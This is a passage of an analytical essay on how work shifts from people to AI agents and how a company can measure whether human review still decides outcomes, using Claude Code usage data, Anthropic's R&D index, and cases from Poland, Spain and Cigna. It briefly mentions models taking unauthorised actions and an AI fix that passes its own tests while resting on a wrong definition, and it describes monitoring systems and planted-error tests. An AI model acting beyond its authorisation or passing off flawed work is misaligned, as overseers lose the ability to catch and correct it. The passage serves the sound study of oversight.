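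The second step moves from the person to the AI because of the first. Chaining only the second and third steps would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for keeping them separate, so the person would normally keep the second step. But the first step takes a person 25 minutes, and the AI nearly always gets it right. The firm can avoid checking the first step separately only if the chain continues unbroken through the second.

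Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage at a step is, if the neighbouring steps suit the AI well enough. They also prove that once the AI performs a step, it keeps the step as its success rates on that step and its neighbours rise. (Both results hold for a step and its two neighbours while the rest of the workflow stays as it is.)

The payment repair shows when skipping a check pays. Suppose X1 reproduces the fault at step 1 and writes the fix at step 2. A check takes 10 minutes after step 1 and 20 minutes after step 2, and X1 succeeds at step 2 in 80 percent of attempts. The expected checking time, in minutes, depends on how reliable X1 is at step 1:

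| X1's success rate at step 1 | Check both steps | Check only step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 60% | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 70% | 39.3 | 35.7 |
| 90% | 36.1 | 27.8 |

In general, if the two checks take *a* and *b* minutes and the success rates are *q₁* and *q₂*, skipping the first check is cheaper when

*b*(1 − *q₁*) < *a* × *q₂*

Whether to check step 1 depends on how the risk of carrying a mistake forward compares with the time the check would take. A company that considers only time stops checking step 1 when reliability is above 60 percent.

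This assumes that the last check catches every earlier mistake. In the repair it may catch none, because X1's wrong definition of a double charge produces a fix that passes its own tests. Ada would accept such a fix as readily as a good one. The expected checking time would fall to 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes, which would look better in the company's records, but one accepted fix in ten would rest on a wrong definition. Compared with checking both steps, the company saves 11 minutes, or about $18.50 at $100 an hour. If a wrong definition costs more than $185 on average, the company loses money overall. Wrong refunds to a few dozen customers would cost more than that.

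By the same formula, a check is worth keeping if it can be made quick enough. If X1 had to state its definition in one paragraph, and Ada could check that in 2 minutes, then at 90 percent reliability checking both steps would take 27.2 minutes and checking only the second would take 27.8.

Keeping one step with a person can also keep neighbouring steps from going to the AI. In another of the paper's examples, two steps that suit the AI alternate with two that don't, and the cheapest arrangement is to do all four by hand. If the firm puts the two suitable steps next to each other, it gives both to the AI. Reserving the approval at step 4 for a person therefore prevents the AI from going straight from the review to the deployment. A company that drops the reservation may save much more than Ada's half hour, and the pressure to drop it will be correspondingly strong.

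Demirer and colleagues found signs of this by combining descriptions of occupations and business processes with records of what people use AI for. Steps done by AI appeared next to one another far more often than chance would explain, and similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. The data can't show that saved checks are the reason, because adjoining steps often need the same files and tools. Another limitation is that a language model ordered the steps for occupations, although the results were similar for business processes ordered by practitioners.

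### A model in which no task comes back

An older model goes further and assumes that the movement has only one direction. Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, imagine a range of tasks from routine to difficult. At each time *t*, every task *θ* has one value if the person does it, *u_H(θ)*, and another if the machine does it, *u_M(θ)*. In each new period the machine gets all the tasks for which

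*u_M(θ) ≥ u_H(θ)*

If the machine's ability at a task never falls, and each task passes from the person to the machine at most once, the division of tasks eventually stops changing. People will keep a substantial share of the tasks, as Alpay and colleagues expect, only if the machine never catches up with them on those tasks.

Alpay and colleagues make assumptions that don't fit together well. One lets the person take a task back whenever the person becomes better at it than the AI, and the next rules this out. The two assumptions contradict each other if people learn, and the second is unnecessary if human ability stays constant, because the AI's lead then can't shrink. They justify the second by saying that a person is unlikely to reclaim a task while the AI goes on improving, but this is a forecast about behaviour and may well be wrong.

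People sometimes reclaim steps from an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. In 7 percent, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and in another 7 percent they had received enough help to carry on alone. These are single steps within a session, so they don't show that whole kinds of work return to people, but a model for dividing work at run time has to allow for them.

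An AI system can also become worse at a particular company's work. A supplier may replace the model with one that is better on average but worse at handling refunds, or a bank may change its rules.

A more serious omission is that the values in the model don't depend on who has been doing the task. Suppose Ben finds 90 percent of serious defects while he reviews code regularly, but only 75 percent after a year without practice, and X1 finds 80 percent. Ben keeps the review if he already has it, because he stays better than X1, but if X1 has it, Ben gets worse and X1 keeps it. Both divisions are stable, and each looks justified because the current performer is the better one. A default setting in the first month may be enough to determine which division the company ends up with. If X1 has the review, the company can get better results in the long run by giving it back to Ben, but it has to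 accept worse reviews until he is back in practice. An allocator that always picks the better performer will never make that switch.

### How users and one AI company have divided the work

Anthropic's study of a large number of real Claude Code sessions, from a time when the tool still asked for approval by default, found that more experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent among those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent (a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop).

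Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is slight, as the news site The Decoder notes, at four more turns in a hundred. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the content of the work in about 3 percent of turns. That could be the right number, but the rate alone doesn't show how many turns needed correcting. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to stay, so their habits may not come from experience alone.

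A second source, the programs that other companies build on Anthropic's models, gives less comfort. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Step-by-step approval is harder when there are more steps, so people were less present where mistakes are harder to see. (Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic can't see any review that happens later in its customers' own systems.)

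Inside Anthropic the change was much faster. In September 2026 the company published an R&D Automation Index as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and development tasks on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent was at least collaborative, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

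The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic got these figures. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's models were therefore rating its own models, and a blind spot they shared would affect both the work and its rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

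Outside evidence is limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's data and staff from August to October. It found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. That is compatible with an index that puts the share of work Claude doesn't lead at 74 percent. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

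Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how much control people have, because the definition of AL4 requires a supervising person but not any particular kind of supervision. A researcher who reads every line of an experiment's code can count the same as one who glances at the summary. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. The company's monitoring system for finished work flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The researchers who set the tasks may look at much more than that.

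An AI system can also change the division of tasks by doing things it isn't authorised to do. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

### When the movement is justified

Much of this movement may be sensible. If the classifier stops 89 percent of dangerous commands and a tired person stops 14 percent, moving the check to the classifier makes the user safer. Anthropic found a smaller difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm,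 so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In another study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject handed over more work per instruction and succeeded more often. This also suggests that people don't hand over work only out of fatigue or ignorance, since experts would then have kept more of it. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

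These points are convincing for individual commands, whose risks a classifier can often recognise from the command itself. They apply less well to approving a release. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions that make high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include deploying a fix to the payment service.

Longer runs, fewer interventions and more steps done by the AI can appear in usage data because of either better performance or lost control. The two differ in what happens when conditions change. If a company gives X1 the reviews because X1 is good at them, it should take some back after an update makes X1 worse. If X1 has the reviews because of a default setting or its place in a chain of steps, they will stay with X1 until somebody changes the setting or the neighbouring steps.

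The new default in Claude Code could help measure how much the setting, rather than the models' performance, affects automatic approval. In August, auto mode was on by default for three plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on themselves. Both groups had access to the same models. If automatic approval rose sharply in the first group and hardly changed in the second, the setting would explain most of the difference, though the two groups also contain different kinds of users.

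For a single step, the company has to compare the AI with a person who has had recent practice. It could let Ben review code regularly for two months, then give him and X1 the same set of past fixes, with defects that later came to light in the live service. If X1 finds more of the defects, the company has a good reason to leave the review with X1, however X1 originally got it. If Ben finds more and the company still sends everything to X1, something other than performance is deciding who reviews. This test works for step 3 because a company soon collects enough defects. For step 4, with four dangerous fixes a year, it would take decades of releases to detect a difference of five percentage points. The company would instead have to construct dangerous fixes and see who stops them.

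## How to tell whether a person still decides

A company that creates dangerous fixes to compare X1 with Ben can also slip a few of them in among the fixes Ada is routinely asked to approve at step 4. Whether she stops them is evidence about who actually decides.

Anyone can look up the nominal allocation in the specification. To establish the actual allocation, the company has to ask what would have happened if the AI had given a different result in the same case. Suppose X2 recommends releasing a fix and Ada approves it. X2 determined the result if Ada would have refused the same fix had X2 recommended refusal, whereas Ada determined it if she would have approved the fix either way.

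Companies can't test Ada by giving her the same fix twice, because she would remember it, so they rely on indirect measures. They can count how often people change the AI's result, time how long people take, plant errors and see who catches them, or compare final decisions with judgements people made before seeing the AI's output. All four need records that many companies don't keep. For example, if the software overwrites X1's draft with Ben's final version, nobody can later count what Ben changed.

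### How often people change the result

The override rate is the share of cases in which the person changes the AI's result. It is cheap to calculate, and it mixes three things together. Let *e* be the share of the AI's results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the person changes, and *f* the share of right results that the person changes by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

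*r = e × d + (1 − e) × f*

A company that knows only *r* can't work out the other three. Suppose X1 proposes 10,000 refunds a year, Ben confirms or changes each one, and he never changes a correct refund (so *f* = 0). Two very different situations produce the same rate:

| | Accurate system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed by X1 | 125 | 1,000 |
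| Wrong refunds that Ben changes | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refunds that customers receive | 25 | 900 |
| Planted errors that Ben would catch, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |

Only the last row tells the company, while it can still do something about it, which situation it is in. (A reviewer who changed every hundredth refund without looking would also have an override rate of 1 percent.)

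Counsellors in Poland's public employment service overrode their software even less often. From 2014, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. About a third were in the third profile, which in practice gave access to almost no help. Counsellors could change the profile. According to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had used the option at least once. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, so at that rate a counsellor would have changed one or two of their profiles.

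Half the counsellors evidently knew how to change a profile, so ignorance can't explain the low rate. Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors. The system's accuracy also seems an unlikely explanation, because Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective, and 44 percent of local job centres considered it useless in their daily work.

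But the rate also leaves out decisions that counsellors did make. They entered the answers the software used to calculate the profile, and people's circumstances often didn't fit the 22 reasons it offered for difficulty in finding work, which didn't include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless client's main problem was having no address, while another looked for a health problem to enter. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the person expected. A counsellor who steers the answers influences the outcome before there is a profile to override, and the record shows only that the profile was accepted.

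In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool could use. Poland stopped the profiling in 2019.

In Spain, police officers ask women who report violence by a partner questions and enter the answers into a system called VioGén, which calculates the risk of another attack. Officers may overrule the result, but The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) found that they accepted it about 95 percent of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure, citing a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas also restates it as 95 percent of *officers* leaving the score alone, which is a different claim. The Polish figures show that the share of results accepted can differ widely from the share of staff who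 never change one, since half the counsellors there had changed a profile although they left more than 99 percent of profiles as they were.

The direction in which people can change a score also matters. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the case counts as agreement with the algorithm.

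The New York Times also found that dozens of women whom the software had rated at low or no risk were later murdered. These deaths are terrible, but they don't establish that the scores were uninformative or that officers would have judged better. About 85 percent of more than 100,000 active cases were rated at low or no risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one woman in 5,000 is killed among 85,000 at low risk and one in 1,500 among 15,000 at higher risk. The low-risk group then has 17 deaths and the higher-risk group has 10, even though the score has correctly separated them. Judging the officers would require comparing outcomes in the cases where they changed the rating with outcomes in the cases where they left it alone. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the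 system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit.

VioGén is still in use, and Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026) records an agreement for the region of Extremadura to join. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new protocol in January 2025, under which the software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk and officers must enter more information. Officials called this a long-planned update and said the system had helped police with limited resources to protect women. Each of the four remaining risk levels now comes with mandatory protective measures, according to *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026), so an officer who accepts a score also accepts the minimum protection that goes with it.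 The 95 percent figure dates from 2014, so it doesn't measure how often officers accept scores under these rules.

### How long people take

Time per case is most useful as evidence when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the file. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks each claim against a list of the tests Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that don't match can go to a company doctor, who signs denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

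At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 claims took 100 hours of work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to process fifty claims. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctors nominally performed the review, but a list had already determined the result.

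Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them, and that no patient is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. Even if the last point is true, patients still get the bill. Cigna declined to answer further questions and, in its reply as reported, gave no other figure for the time per case. Two members sued in California, and Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

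Longer review times are much harder to interpret. Cigna's internal targets from early 2022 allowed four minutes to decide whether to authorise an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. Although this is far longer than 1.2 seconds, Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do these cases properly in that time.

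Poland's interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each required question. Some counsellors may have already known the person and needed no more time, while others may have skipped questions and guessed the answers.

An average can also hide rushed reviews. If Ben spends ten seconds on each of nine fixes and 48 and a half minutes on the tenth, he averages five minutes per fix. And if a window stays open for 20 minutes, he may have been reading or at lunch. The company would learn more by having two careful engineers review a sample of fixes, noting their fastest time, and counting how many of Ben's reviews were faster. It shouldn't set a target for review time, because anyone can meet one by waiting before they click.

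### Whether people catch planted errors

When the company plants errors, it controls whether the AI's result is right, so it can observe *d* directly. Five errors are enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the table. The attentive one, who catches 80 percent, has a 94 percent chance of catching at least three of the five, compared with less than 1 percent for the inattentive one. Smaller differences require far more planted errors, about 300 per reviewer to reliably distinguish one who catches 80 percent from one who catches 70.

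The company also has to check what Ben does with correct results, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. Once it has estimated both *d* and *f*, it can turn the earlier formula round and estimate how often the AI is wrong:

*e = (r − f) / (d − f)*

A reviewer who overrides 1 percent of X1's outputs, and never a correct one, could be catching 80 percent of its errors or only 10 percent. X1 would be wrong 1.25 percent of the time in the first case and 10 percent of the time in the second.

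This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. If the company plants refunds with an extra zero, Ben may catch all of them and still let through every refund based on X1's wrong definition of a double charge. The planted errors should therefore come from past incidents, including ones that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the planted commands even though these were clearly dangerous, so people would probably do worse with subtle errors.

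Planting errors also makes them more common. If four of 200 fixes a year are dangerous and the company plants 20 more dangerous ones, Ada meets a dangerous fix about once in nine cases instead of once in fifty. She is likely to become more watchful, so the test overstates how watchful she would be without it. The company still benefits from her extra watchfulness as long as it keeps planting errors. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

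Someone has to make sure a planted error does no harm if the reviewer misses it. In the repair, the installation script could keep a list of planted versions and refuse to deploy them. Neither the approver nor X1 should be able to see the list. The company should tell Ada and Ben that it plants errors, but not when. Otherwise, they may reasonably see the first one they find as a trap.

### What people thought before they saw the AI's answer

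If Ben commits to an answer before he opens X1's, as a guard against automation bias, the company also gets a measurement, because it then has three answers for each case: Ben's first, X1's, and Ben's final one. For numerical judgements, psychologists calculate the *weight of advice*:

*(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

If Ben first puts the risk of a fix at 40 out of 100, X1 puts it at 80 and Ben settles on 70, the weight he gives X1's advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it.

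When a decision has only two possible answers, the informative cases are those in which the first judgements differ. Suppose that Ben and X1 disagree on 30 of 200 fixes, with X1 right on 20 and Ben right on 10. After seeing X1's answers, Ben adopts them in 27 cases, including all 20 in which X1 is right, so he ends up wrong on seven. Alone, he would have been wrong on 20 of the 30, and X1 on 10.

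Ben and X1 together did better than either would have done alone, but X1's answer prevailed in 27 of the 30 disputed cases. This is a good result for a company that cares only about errors, but it should worry a company that reserved the step so that a person would decide, particularly because Ben had the right answer in seven of those cases and gave it up.

The 170 cases in which they agreed from the start are less reassuring than they look, because the fault description Ben read first may already have contained X1's definition of a double charge.

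Asking for a first judgement also changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the company asks Ben for one in only one case out of ten, he may take more care in those cases than in the others. A less intrusive method is to withhold X1's recommendation at random. If Ada refuses 6 percent of releases without a recommendation and 1 percent with one, the recommendation is affecting her decisions, but someone still has to find out whether it makes them better or worse.

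### What the law counts as a person's decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under the official guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Having an employee click a button is therefore not enough. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. The consultation acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

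In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which someone other than the nominal decision-maker had arguably made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant wanted SCHUFA to disclose more about it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

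In C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank would be responsible for the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not be responsible for any decision.

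In effect, the Court considered who actually made the decision, not who was officially assigned it. But it didn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and an override rate doesn't measure that reliance. One loan officer might read every application in full and agree with the score 99 times in 100 without depending on it, while another with the same rate might never look beyond the score. Testing both officers with planted errors, or without showing them the scores, would show a court which one draws strongly on the scores.

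Many uses of AI fall outside this rule. Police decisions come under a separate EU directive. Article 22 would probably not apply to step 4 of the payment repair, because approving a release is not a decision about an individual. It might apply if X1 froze a customer's account. National rules can have similar gaps. Eticas points out that a Spanish law on automated administrative actions, which includes auditing duties, covers only systems with no human involvement. The law does not cover VioGén because an officer confirms the score, even if the officer nearly always leaves it unchanged.

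The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute. Its provisions on automated decisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records, companies may now make significant decisions without a person in many more situations than before. They must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result, so the test now mostly determines whether people get these safeguards.

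The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The British data protection regulator's guidance on AI, much of which predates the Act, already requires more than a signature from reviewers, who should actively weigh the recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance also warns against applying recommendations routinely. A regulator could check some of this with the measures above, but the guidance sets no minimum for any of them.

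Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

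None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed areas include police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which seems to cover VioGén, but VioGén's formula may be too simple to count as AI under the Act. The psychologist in charge of VioGén described the formula to AlgorithmWatch as a "simple algorithm".

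Article 14 also requires only that overseers be able to reverse the AI's output. Poland's software would have met this requirement, because every counsellor could change the profile.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, considers human oversight requirements harmful. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and that the requirement legitimises flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to defend, since a person supposedly makes the final decision, and can blame that person when the tool fails.

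He proposes placing the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could review the justification before the agency went ahead.

A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first part of his argument. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it,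 because their own preferences still affected what they chose.

In an earlier summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2024) stated that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. This seems to contradict the later emphasis on their following it, but the two findings are compatible if people followed both systems at the same low rate. Either way, a company that measured how often its staff overrode the AI would have got the same result for a fair system and an unfair one.

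In other experiments, AI influenced people's decisions more strongly. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular race. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased system, but with a biased system they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 percent of the time.

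But overseers don't always defer to a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) and found that people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The effect did not appear in a test of 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, which would mean people can learn to oversee better, at least for a while.

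One reply to Green is that oversight is supposed to do more than correct errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination as parts of fairness. A woman who reports her husband to the police may need an officer to listen to her, even if the officer's judgement doesn't make the score more accurate. This is a good reason to have an officer present, but it doesn't show that the officer decides the level of protection. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds does not provide even accountability or empathy.

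Other critics accept that oversight often fails but want to repair it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws include too little about the quality of oversight and about how overseers fit into the way an organisation is run. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, for instance by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish profiling, finds that how well caseworkers could oversee the system depended on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as the limits of human attention. Caseworkers would probably have changed more profiles if they had had fewer clients and the software hadn't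 warned them that it was recording their changes.

These repairs are worth making, but they don't answer Green's point about legitimacy, because an agency can announce them as easily as it can announce oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPS), warns against several assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means of overriding the system, and that people and machines work better together.

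The history of the Polish system also supports Green's argument. The counsellors, who were supposed to be the safeguard, changed one profile in 170. The profiling ended because of campaigners, auditors, the human rights commissioner and the judges of the Constitutional Court, who all looked at the system as a whole. But that took five years, and in the meantime nearly every unemployed person the software put in the third profile stayed there.

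An organisation that relies on human reviewers should have to publish how many planted errors they catch and how it chose those errors. This requirement would serve both Green's demand for evidence and the demand for better oversight. Cigna's doctors could not have passed such a test at 1.2 seconds per claim. The company could test Ada's approvals this way before it puts X1 to work, and again whenever her workload or X1's model changes.
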